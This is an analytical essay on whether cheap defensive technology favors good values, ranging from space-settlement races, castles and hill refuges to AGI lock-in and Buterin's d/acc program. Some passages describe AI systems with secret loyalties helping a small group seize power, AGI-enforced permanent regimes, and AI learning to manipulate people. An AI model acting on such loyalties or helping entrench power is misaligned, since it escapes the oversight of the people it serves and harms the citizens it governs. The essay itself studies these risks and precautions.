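The strategy works less well for people whose main concern is suffering. Creating happy people can wait until the race is over, but anyone who wants to prevent suffering during the race has to act before it ends. If that takes even a year longer than their neighbors are willing to wait, those neighbors could take every galaxy.

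### Strong defenses raise the prize for arriving first

If settlers can't hold what they reach, they have less reason to hurry. Suppose two rivals race to a galaxy worth 100. Whoever arrives first has a chance s of keeping it, and otherwise the rival takes it. Arriving first rather than second is then worth

100s − 100(1 − s) = 100(2s − 1)

Suppose also that each rival's chance of arriving first depends on spending on speed, according to the contest formula in which m is decisiveness. Each rival then spends m/4 of the value of arriving first.

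| Chance that the first to arrive keeps the galaxy | Value of arriving first | Each rival's spending if m is 1 | Each rival's spending if m is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 percent | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 90 percent | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 percent | 100 | 25 | 50 |

When possession is completely secure and m is 2, the two rivals together spend as much on the race as the galaxy is worth. A race between starships could easily be that decisive, since a small difference in speed determines who arrives first. The table leaves out spending on weapons, which strong defenses would reduce. So a high k could replace a wasteful war with a wasteful race. The race would still be better, since nobody has to die in it, but it would reward the fastest settlers and let them keep their winnings permanently.

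### Dividing space in advance

Rivals could avoid the race by agreeing who gets which galaxies before anyone leaves. The distribution of land in Oklahoma is a small precedent. In April 1889, about 50,000 people raced for homesteads in central Oklahoma, and some sneaked in early to claim the best land. In 1901 the US government held a lottery for about 13,000 homesteads in another part of the territory, so speed no longer helped. Both methods distributed land that the government had taken from Native American nations, and an orderly division can be very unjust to people who have no say in it.

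Current space law doesn't divide territory or resources among countries. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as their territory, but a 2015 US law lets American companies own the materials they extract. This is close to a rule that whoever extracts the materials first owns them.

Strong defenses would make an agreed division hard to enforce after launch, just as they would let settlers refuse inspectors. Groups from the same solar system would also be tempted to cheat, because leaving a year early at the same speed could let one group take everything. They would need to enforce the agreement before anyone left. Hanson (2008) similarly argues that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or treat them gently depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

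An agreement could also cover how settlers behave. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay recommends a compromise in which people worried about suffering stop opposing space settlement in exchange for stronger safeguards. If every ship had to carry the same safeguards, careful settlers wouldn't fall behind careless ones from the same home. A locust-like group would probably refuse, and the others would have to stop it from launching. But they wouldn't need distant aliens to agree, because slower ships would lose little ground to them. Even if the safeguards slowed every ship from 0.99 to 0.98 of light speed, a rival civilization a billion light-years away would get only 2.5 million light-years farther before the two met.

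## Does cheap defense favor good values or only whoever is already in place?

Whoever holds a galaxy when its defenses become strong may keep it permanently, and something similar could happen to countries on Earth. A high k protects cruel and badly run communities as well as gentle ones.

War sometimes selects against cruelty. A regime that terrorizes its people may have a poor economy and disloyal soldiers, so a freer neighbor can outgrow it and eventually overthrow it. Suppose the two start at equal size and spend the same share of their wealth on arms, but the regime grows by 1 percent a year and its neighbor by 3 percent. If an attacker must outspend a defender by a factor of k to win, the neighbor can overthrow the regime after about 35 years when k is 2, 117 years when k is 10, and 352 years when k is 1,000. If growth stops first, the neighbor may never become strong enough. Cheap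 defense therefore weakens selection against both cruel and gentle values.

Whether cheap defense helps good values depends on who would win a war without it. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) sees no reason why people with the correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. Suppose people with good values hold a tenth of the world's resources, and a war would give everything to one winner. If their chance of winning is also a tenth, cheap defense leaves their expected share unchanged and only removes the uncertainty. If ruthlessness wins wars and their chance is one in fifty, cheap defense raises their expected share fivefold. But if free societies fight better and their chance is one in two, cheap defense cuts their expected share by four-fifths.

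### Castles and cannon

In medieval Europe many castles belonged to barons. Desierto and Koyama (2026), in *Castles*, model a coalition of king and barons that keeps order, in which each member has his own economic and military resources. A baron's most important resource was his castle, and a king who couldn't easily crush his barons had a reason to bargain with them. This account challenges the view, common among historians, that baronial castles were a sign of weak states because kings had no monopoly on violence.

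Peasants benefited less from castles. During the English civil war of King Stephen's reign (1135–1154), the Peterborough Chronicle records that lords forced people to build castles, then filled them with men who imprisoned and tortured villagers for their money. Monks wrote the chronicle near some of the worst violence, so historians doubt that the whole country suffered as much. The next king, Henry II, demolished many of the castles that barons had built without permission, which probably helped villagers at the barons' expense.

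*War and the Birth of the Nation State* (Bean, 1973) argued that professional infantry strengthened kings against their barons, and that cannon strengthened kings further once the guns could destroy castles, around 1450. When France drove out the English in the following years, heavy guns could bring down tall walls within hours. *A Spatial Approach to Structural Change* (1989) doubts that professional soldiers or growing trade can explain why the French king Charles VII recovered so quickly between 1435 and 1445. It attributes his recovery to better artillery projectiles, which increased the advantage of fighting on a large scale. The French state apparently intervened less in the economy afterward, so gaining power didn't necessarily make a state more intrusive.

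New forts then restored states' defense against one another, but not barons' defense against the state. *Guns and Government* (2017) describes the *trace italienne*, a low, geometric style of fort that could withstand cannon fire and brought back long sieges. These forts were enormously expensive. If the smallest fort that can resist cannon costs 200, a baron worth 100 can't buy protection however high k is, while a king worth 5,000 can buy several. Long sieges also required larger armies. According to *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective*, historians have argued that the resulting arms race pushed leading powers to bankruptcy and beyond, and that governments raised the money by strengthening royal power at the expense of local autonomy.

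Historians still disagree about how much of this to attribute to weapons. Tallett and Trim, in their book on European warfare from about 1350 to 1750, note that several grand narratives of world history depend on how warfare changed and how that affected power within states. Historians widely accept that the rising cost of war helped central governments grow. Few now think that gunpowder did this alone, since a king already needed taxes and officials to buy artillery.

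### Valleys and hills

Mountains have protected whole communities as well as lords. In 1315, at Morgarten, men from Schwyz and its allies ambushed a Habsburg army on a narrow road below steep slopes and routed it. Several Alpine communities governed themselves for centuries through open-air assemblies of their male citizens. This self-government was real, although historians now regard William Tell as a legend and the Swiss pact of 1291 as one of many regional alliances.

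The Swiss did not extend self-government to everyone. They conquered the Aargau in 1415 and ruled it as subject territory until 1798. When the Leventina valley revolted against the canton of Uri in 1755, Uri crushed the revolt and executed its leaders. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden denied women the vote in cantonal affairs until 1990, when Switzerland's highest court overruled them, a decision that a canton with perfect defenses could have ignored.

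In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott described a larger refuge, the hills that stretch from Vietnam to northeastern India. He argued that many hill peoples descended from people who had fled the taxes, forced labor and conscription of the valley kingdoms. Armies struggled to move through the hills, and farmers there grew root crops, which tax collectors couldn't easily find or seize. Scott thought this protection lasted until about 1950, after which roads and aircraft let governments reach the hills. Critics such as the historian Victor Lieberman replied that geography explains much of what Scott attributed to avoiding the state. The dispute is mainly about how many people fled to the hills and how much their flight shaped the societies there.

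The hills also sheltered slaveholders. Some clans of the Nuosu, in the Liangshan mountains of southwestern China, kept slaves into the 1950s, many of them captives from the lowlands. The Communist government ended this slavery after 1956 and put down armed resistance to its reforms. Losing the protection of the hills thus ended slavery there, but it also exposed the freed people to a government whose policies caused the famine of 1959–1961. Buterin cites both the Swiss and the Southeast Asian hills in favor of defensive technology. They show that barriers can protect freedom, but the people in power behind a barrier still decide who is free.

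### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Craftsmen could make muskets almost anywhere, which helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Tanks and bombers favored industrial states. By Orwell's count, the number of states able to wage war on a grand scale had fallen from five in 1939 to three.

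Orwell feared that the bomb would complete this process. Two or three huge states might agree never to use it on one another, while their subjects lost all power to revolt. None could conquer the others, and the result could be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity.

Part of this forecast came true, since no nuclear power has conquered another. But Orwell also expected the bomb to make subject peoples' situation even more hopeless, and within three decades most of Europe's colonies were independent. Algerian rebels with light weapons outlasted France, which tested its first nuclear bomb during the war. Nuclear weapons hadn't replaced rifles in the fight to control a population, so Orwell's rule about cheap weapons may have been more accurate than his prediction.

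Orwell's rule concerns the price of a useful weapon, which is different from k. Cheap rifles can help villagers keep out an army or help a militia take over the village. He acknowledged that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the police state or returned the world to barbarism.

### Two balances

Assadi writes that a strong defensive advantage might let "local authorities" ignore competitive pressures. Those authorities may want different things from the people they govern, so a community's fate depends both on how hard it is for outsiders to invade and on how hard it is for people to overthrow their rulers.

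| | Rulers are hard to overthrow | Rulers are easier to overthrow or defy |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't easily invade | North Korea today | The Soviet Union in 1991 |
| Outsiders can invade | Cambodia under Pol Pot | Poland in the eighteenth century |

The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, but they couldn't protect the government from its own republics, citizens and officials. Pol Pot's regime crushed opposition at home and then fell to a Vietnamese invasion. Poland's elected kings had little power over their nobles, and three neighbors divided the country among themselves.

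A single defense can affect both the balance between a community and its attackers and the balance between a ruler and his subjects. A town wall protects the whole town, while a castle protects the lord and leaves the village outside. The argument that cheap defense favors gentle values assumes that defenses protect whole communities, but they may protect only the rulers.

Cheap external defense can also weaken people's bargaining power at home, because their rulers need less from them. Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* compares European states to protection rackets run by coercive, self-seeking entrepreneurs. Yet European rulers who needed money and soldiers for their wars often granted rights in return. In the example of the town worth 100, the spending needed to keep it safe falls from 80 to 10 when k rises from 1.25 to 10. The ruler could return the other 70 to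 the townspeople, or keep it and spend some on secret police.

The balance of power within a country has always depended partly on whether soldiers and police obey orders. In October 1989 about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces didn't fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. AI police and soldiers would fire when ordered to unless they had been designed to refuse. If machines also did most of the work, a general strike would no longer hurt the government. The same systems could guard the border, so a regime could need the loyalty of only the few people who controlled the machines to be safe from both invasion and revolt.

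Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* summarizes an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems could be loyal to one leader rather than institutions, or have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. The group might also have exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, cyberattack or weapons development. Suggested precautions include requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and giving citizens excellent AI advisers. These precautions have to come early, because a ruler who already controls the army can cancel them.

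### How a regime could become permanent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of society locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterward. A locked-in society can still change, for example by repeating a cycle of booms and busts. Its rulers may even be able to choose a different path but never want to.

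MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how a government could use AGI to preserve a constitution. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, then build police and military robots that obey the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. It would periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had changed their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

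Rulers might also preserve themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Other rulers might design citizens who sincerely approve of them and so need no surveillance.

Past regimes also fell because of new inventions, natural disasters, their own mistakes and foreign enemies. MacAskill expects better forecasting to prevent many mistakes and disasters, and inventions to stop causing upheaval once there is little left to discover. A single dominant power could remove the danger from foreign enemies, and strong defenses could remove it for many regimes at once. Castles and trenches favored defenders only for a time. For these regimes to stay safe from foreign enemies, defense would need to keep its advantage until invention ends and afterward.

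A regime wouldn't need all these abilities at the start. MacAskill suggests that rulers who are secure for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. But each period must be safer than the last for this to produce permanent rule. If the chance of losing power stays at 10 percent per period, the regime has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods. If the chance halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

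Copying software and storing it safely are already routine. It is much less certain that anyone can give an AGI a constitution as its goal and have the AGI apply it sensibly to situations the constitution's writers did not foresee. If the AGI misunderstood the constitution, the original copy would share the misunderstanding and approve of its successors' mistakes.

Lock-in could also preserve good values, which is part of its appeal. MacAskill points out that people might think it reckless not to entrench their values if a fascist regime could otherwise replace them with its own. Fascists could use the same reasoning to justify entrenching their values against democracy.

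### When nobody can intervene

In December 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia, and within two weeks it overthrew a regime that had caused the deaths of well over a million people. If Cambodia's borders had been impassable, the killing could have continued.

Better defenses deter rescuers sooner than conquerors, because rescuers don't recover their costs by looting. Suppose a cruel regime holds wealth worth 100 and spends 20 on defense, and an attacker must spend k times as much as the regime spends on defense to win. A conqueror will spend up to 100 to take the wealth, while a neighbor will spend up to 50 to save strangers. The neighbor gives up once k exceeds 2.5, but the conqueror is still willing to attack until k reaches 5. Between those values, the neighbor won't rescue the regime's victims, but they can still suffer a war of conquest.

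Rescue has been rare even where it was feasible. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and light weapons murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. A Rwandan rebel army finally defeated them, but no foreign government sent an army to do so. Vietnam invaded Cambodia partly in response to Cambodian raids across its border, so a regime that harmed only its own people might have survived longer. Governments have also used rescue as an excuse for conquest, as Hitler did when he claimed to be protecting Germans in Czechoslovakia.

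The historical record therefore suggests that people would lose less from the end of intervention than the Cambodian case implies. But past atrocities ended when the regime responsible fell, if not before, and those of a permanent regime could continue indefinitely. MacAskill thinks people who seek enough power to become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture enemies for entertainment. Outsiders could offer to pay such a ruler to stop, but that would give other rulers a reason to start torturing people.

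### Many secure communities

A world of many secure communities could still be safer than one with a single ruler. Suppose every government independently has a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Under one world government, there is a 20 percent chance that everybody lives in tyranny. With ten separate governments, the chance that all ten become tyrannies is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. Strong defenses would keep a tyranny from spreading but would also make it hard for outsiders to help the people inside. Having separate governments would help less if they all used the same AI to run their police, because their risks would no longer be independent.

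Variety also lets communities learn from one another's mistakes. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, which a dictator can avoid. A community that hears about a better way of life can copy it if its rulers let the news in and haven't already fixed their values.

People who can leave may not need rescue, and fear of losing them may restrain their rulers. Suppose a farmer could keep 60 a year in the hills, and moving there would cost the equivalent of 10 a year. A valley king who wants the farmer to stay must let him keep at least 50. But people need a way out and somewhere to go. East Germany lost more than 2.5 million people to the West before it closed the way out with the Berlin Wall in 1961. At the Évian Conference in 1938, most of the governments present refused to admit many more Jewish refugees. AI guards could make a border even harder to cross, and small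 children and many artificial minds couldn't leave on their own. As with inspections, communities would have to agree to a right of exit before they became able to refuse it.

Peaceful communities can gain influence by being rich and pleasant to live in. West Germany absorbed East Germany in 1990 without a war. Communities can also trade: if one cares most about wilderness and another about supporting a large population, they can exchange land so that both get more of what they value. MacAskill counts the loss of such trades among the harms of dictatorship. But a regime whose machines produce everything it wants has little reason to trade, and people who own nothing have little to offer. MacAskill expects that even with trade and gifts, the final division of star systems would depend heavily on the initial division.

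All these benefits depend on good communities holding a substantial share of resources when defenses become strong. MacAskill therefore recommends preventing autocracies from becoming dominant and setting major new institutions to expire unless people renew them. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. But a government that nobody can invade or overthrow could ignore its expiry date, unless its police and soldiers are machines that will stop obeying it on that date.

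## Can defensive technology be put ahead on purpose?

Because the timing of strong defenses matters, some people have tried to change the order in which inventions arrive. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the first may have been the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors and taught cities to withstand sieges, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Qin still conquered the other states, and some scholars think that Mohists working in Qin wrote parts of the surviving manual on siege defense.

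### Changing the order of inventions

The modern version of the idea is differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. Bostrom assumed that people can hasten or delay an invention with large commercial potential but can't permanently stop it. His main example was self-copying microscopic machines that could destroy the biosphere. He wanted defenses in place before many independent powers could build such machines.

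Sandberg's survey of past bans supports this assumption. None of the bans was fully effective, but bans work best when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Nuclear weapons need such facilities, and few people want to clone humans. Encryption software, which is easy to copy and hide, escaped US export controls in the 1990s.

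In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) restated the principle for research funders and regulators. They distinguish between safety technologies, which modify the dangerous technology (such as code locks on nuclear weapons); defensive technologies, which limit its harm without changing it (such as vaccines); and substitutes, which replace it (such as solar power in place of coal). They conclude that people can sometimes both foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the same argument.

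Solar power is good evidence that people can speed up a technology. The price of panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by nearly 90 percent. Governments that subsidized expensive panels early helped make later ones cheap. Early buyers of germicidal lamps, which disinfect air, might bring down the price of the lamps in the same way.

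To see why timing matters, suppose rivals will have a new weapon in six years, but the defense against it will take ten. If each unprotected year carries a 10 percent chance of a successful attack, the chance of at least one during the four-year gap is 34 percent. Getting the defense two years sooner or delaying the weapon by two years cuts this to 19 percent, and doing both closes the gap.

Speeding up everything can also help. If the weapon and the defense both took half as long, the gap would be only two years. This is partly why Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before self-copying machines. But AI may speed up research much more than installation. Suppose the weapon's six years are all research, while the defense needs five years of research and five of installation. If AI makes research five times as fast, the weapon arrives after 1.2 years and the defense after 6, so the gap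 grows from 4 years to 4.8.

### Buterin's program

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) joined a debate between people who wanted to build AI as fast as possible and people who feared it. Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good, but argued that the pursuit of profit wouldn't produce the safest technologies without deliberate effort. He called his approach d/acc, where the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. He differs from Bostrom mainly on decentralization. Bostrom was willing to rely on surveillance and, as a last resort, on preemptive force against countries that refused to cooperate, while Buterin wants defenses that work even if nobody can trust the people in charge.

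He divides defense into four areas. Physical defense covers threats from large objects and includes local solar power and satellite internet, which help people survive when supply chains fail. Biological defense covers pathogens. Cyber defense covers attacks such as theft from a digital wallet, where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. Informational defense covers cases where they may not agree, such as political misinformation. His favorite example of informational defense is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that publishes a correction when users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

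Buterin also claims that free societies do better where defense is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects fighting until the strongest party rules, or until someone offers protection and then never gives up power. He cites Switzerland and the hills of Southeast Asia, though their records are mixed. He also contrasts maritime powers with the empires of the Eurasian steppe. Britain complicates this contrast because the sea helped protect freedom at home, but the British navy also helped the country conquer about a quarter of the world's land.

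### If there isn't much time

Some AI safety researchers objected that superintelligence might arrive before the defenses, so people would also have to slow the dangerous technology. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling argument against his first essay and proposed two responses.

The milder response is legal liability for AI users, the companies that offer AI services, and developers. Buterin also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory's DNA machine has a 1 percent chance of being hijacked for an attack that does $10 million of damage to others. Liability gives the laboratory a reason to spend up to $100,000 on preventing this. If the damage would be $10 billion, the expected harm is $100 million, but a laboratory worth $50 million has a reason to spend only $500,000, because it can't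 lose more than it is worth.

If liability isn't enough, Buterin would require industrial AI hardware to contain a chip that stops it from running without new signatures each week from three international bodies. These bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two by withholding a signature. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so a government couldn't exempt its own military. Buterin calls this a stopgap, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

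The scheme would let any one of the three bodies force a shutdown by withholding its signature. If each had an independent 5 percent chance per year of doing so for bad reasons, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be 14 percent per year. A body could also demand concessions for signing, and its leverage would grow as economies came to depend on AI. The scheme would also need the cooperation of the major chipmakers and governments, so if time is short, even d/acc needs broad international agreement.

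*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) notes that scaling up a technology slowly buys time for laws and safety research, which matters more if harms are harder to fix at a large scale. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that fixed rules for slowing AI can backfire. In its model, when safety research is only a quarter as productive as expected, a ceiling on risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because a smaller risk can add up to more if it lasts longer. For example, a 2 percent monthly risk adds up to 18 percent over 10 months, but a 1 percent monthly risk adds up to 30 percent over 36 months. The result depends on how the model measures danger over time, but it is a good reason to tie any pause to progress on defenses.

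Ishtiaque reported in October 2026 (*AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*) that Buterin thought AI might weaken the cryptography behind digital money and private messages. This would damage one of the program's best tools, since encryption protects people without a central guardian. Less than two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

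Buterin also criticized "Plan C", a strategy discussed by the essayist Scott Alexander in which safety-minded AI laboratories would gain a lead over less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. The plan depends on the winner giving up power afterward. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin warned that it could create mistrust even among the safety-minded laboratories. He preferred broader defenses, divided control of model weights and wider access to open-weight models, which anyone can download. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also includes international oversight among his proposals. His alternative depends on defenses keeping pace with the models that people can download.

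### Money and results so far

Governments and companies now spend substantial sums on defensive technology, though few of them call it d/acc.

| Program | Money | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Balvi, Buterin's fund for open-source work against airborne disease | About $100 million at its start in 2022 | Research on vaccines, clean air and early warning, but no measured effect on a pandemic |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes | Automated systems that found and repaired most of the planted flaws |
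| US federal move to post-quantum cryptography | Estimated cost of $7.1 billion from 2025 to 2035 | Standards published in 2024, with the move still under way |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million of free model use and $4 million in donations | Thousands of serious flaws found, but much slower repair of open-source software |

Balvi's money came from Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency that strangers had sent to Buterin. In January 2026 he set aside another 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, partly for secure open-source software and hardware. The investment firm Entrepreneur First has offered $250,000 each to start-ups working on defensive technology. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation pledged $25 billion in 2025 for health research and protection against the risks of AI.

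Post-quantum cryptography is the clearest success. Sandberg uses it as an example of preparing for a danger before it arrives. AI became a danger before a large quantum computer did, but a replacement was ready. Preparing several replacements also helped, because AI broke one candidate, HAWK, before anyone depended on it.

### Raising k where it matters

Improving a defense that is already good may do very little. If an attacker can win control through any of the three, the country whose k is 10 at its borders, 8 against disease and 0.5 for its computers has a combined ratio of 0.45. Doubling k at the borders raises that ratio only to 0.46, while doubling it for computers raises the ratio to 0.82.

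*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a related reason for pessimism about defensive acceleration. To prevent catastrophe, defenses would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, which it argues is too much to expect. That is a strong argument against relying on defensive acceleration to prevent extinction. Using defenses to change which values selection favors is easier, because attackers only have to lose more than they gain on average.

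Defenses must also reach the people attackers would otherwise choose. Suppose a raider gains 30 from an undefended town and loses 10 attacking a defended one. If the raider can't tell them apart, raiding is worthwhile on average until three-quarters of towns have defenses, and beyond that point even undefended towns are fairly safe. But if the raider can tell them apart, raiding is worthwhile until every town has defenses. Similarly, if burglars can tell which houses have good locks, selling those locks only to the rich would move burglars to poorer streets without making burglary less rewarding.

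### Tools that serve both sides

Many technologies make both attackers and defenders more effective. If a tool makes attackers a times as productive and defenders b times as productive, then

new k = old k × b/a

A tool that makes attackers 10 times as productive and defenders 20 times as productive doubles k, but it also makes targets that haven't adopted it much easier to attack.

People often misjudge whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads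 slowly. By those standards, clean air technology is fairly safe to classify as defensive, while a general-purpose AI model is very hard to classify.

Even a purely defensive technology can help an aggressor by reducing the harm from retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Sharing the defense with rivals removes much of this danger, as it does with protection against disease. Choosing defenses that can't move, such as air filters and fortifications, is only a partial solution, because a country that is safe at home can send more of its soldiers abroad.

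### A leader who pulls away

AI may improve so fast that whoever is ahead can overwhelm any defense. Suppose two rivals start with equal resources, but one doubles its resources every month and the other every six months. After a year the leader has 1,024 times as much as its rival, enough to overcome a k of 1,000. No plausible program of air filters and software repairs could make up for that gap. Buterin's hardware pause and his support for open models are meant to keep it smaller. If they fail, the defenses will matter mainly against weaker attackers.

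AI may also help informational attackers more than defenders. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. Teaching an AI to protect people's judgment is harder, because its trainers first have to know which changes of mind are reasonable. Community Notes doesn't appoint an authority to judge claims, but it can only correct public claims, not what a chatbot tells someone in private.

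Another objection is that destroying order will always be easier than maintaining it. This is often true of a single building or body, but people can copy some things. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of destroying each of five separate copies of a library, the chance of losing them all is one in 100,000. For now, copying protects knowledge much better than it protects people, though Buterin suggests that people might one day upload their minds and keep backups.

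### Who pays, and who gets access

Defenders may need a technology and still not buy enough of it. Suppose an air filter costs a shop $100, saves it $60 and saves its customers $200. The filter is worth installing, but the shop loses $40 by doing so. Governments can solve this with subsidies or building rules. Buterin prefers methods that give officials less control, such as quadratic funding, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from a matching fund. If one person gives $100, the project gets only $100. The method rewards broad support, but a donor can exploit it by posing as many people, and Buterin accepts the criticism that it can become a popularity contest. Unglamorous repairs to widely used software may then get too little funding.

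A good project with many possible funders doesn't need to convince them all. If each of 20 independent funders has a 10 percent chance of supporting it, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. But by the same arithmetic, if each of 20 independent groups has a 10 percent chance of pursuing a dangerous project by mistake, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will.

Decentralization can therefore spread the means of attack as well. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models large organizations that hold the defenses and small groups that gain new capabilities T years later. If capabilities grow by a fraction g each year, the ratio of defensive to dangerous capabilities is proportional to

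(1 + g)ᵀ

With a 20-year lag, this factor is 1.22 at 1 percent annual growth and 1.81 at 3 percent, so faster science makes people safer. But AI could give small groups early access to capabilities that only large organizations now have. At 3 percent growth, the factor falls to 1.29 if small groups immediately get half of those newer capabilities, and to 1.05 if they get 90 percent.

In the model, defenders lose most of their lead when everyone gets the same general capabilities, which is a reason to worry about open-weight AI. However, the model's protectors are large organizations, and Buterin's main fear is that they will become the attackers. He also criticizes people who want to decentralize AI without caring whether it favors defense. The best technologies for his purpose are useful to many people and hard to turn into weapons, which includes air filters but not AI models that can design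 proteins.

### Signs that the program is working

The most direct test would be to hire skilled attackers every year and record how much they must spend to break into typical targets. If that cost grows faster than spending on defense, k is rising. Counting repaired flaws or funded vaccines can't show this, because attackers may be improving too. For disease, large randomized trials could show whether improving the air in buildings reduces infections.

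Attackers' income is another useful measure. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments to computer criminals fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. Better defense could explain the drop, but police also disrupted one of the largest gangs that year. A decline lasting many years, across many gangs, would be stronger evidence, especially if small towns and poor countries, which are the most likely targets, benefited along with large companies.

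To show that d/acc deserves credit, its supporters would also have to find that defenses arrived sooner in areas they funded than in similar areas they didn't, and before attackers could exploit the gap. It would count against the program if well-protected states became more willing to attack others, or if a few suppliers gained the power to switch off everyone's defenses.

The effect on values would take much longer to appear. Bostrom distinguishes groups that lose everything from groups that keep what they have while their share of the total shrinks. If gentle communities survived, that would be evidence that defenses had protected them from conquest. They would also have to hold their share over many generations to show that selection no longer favored ruthlessness in general.
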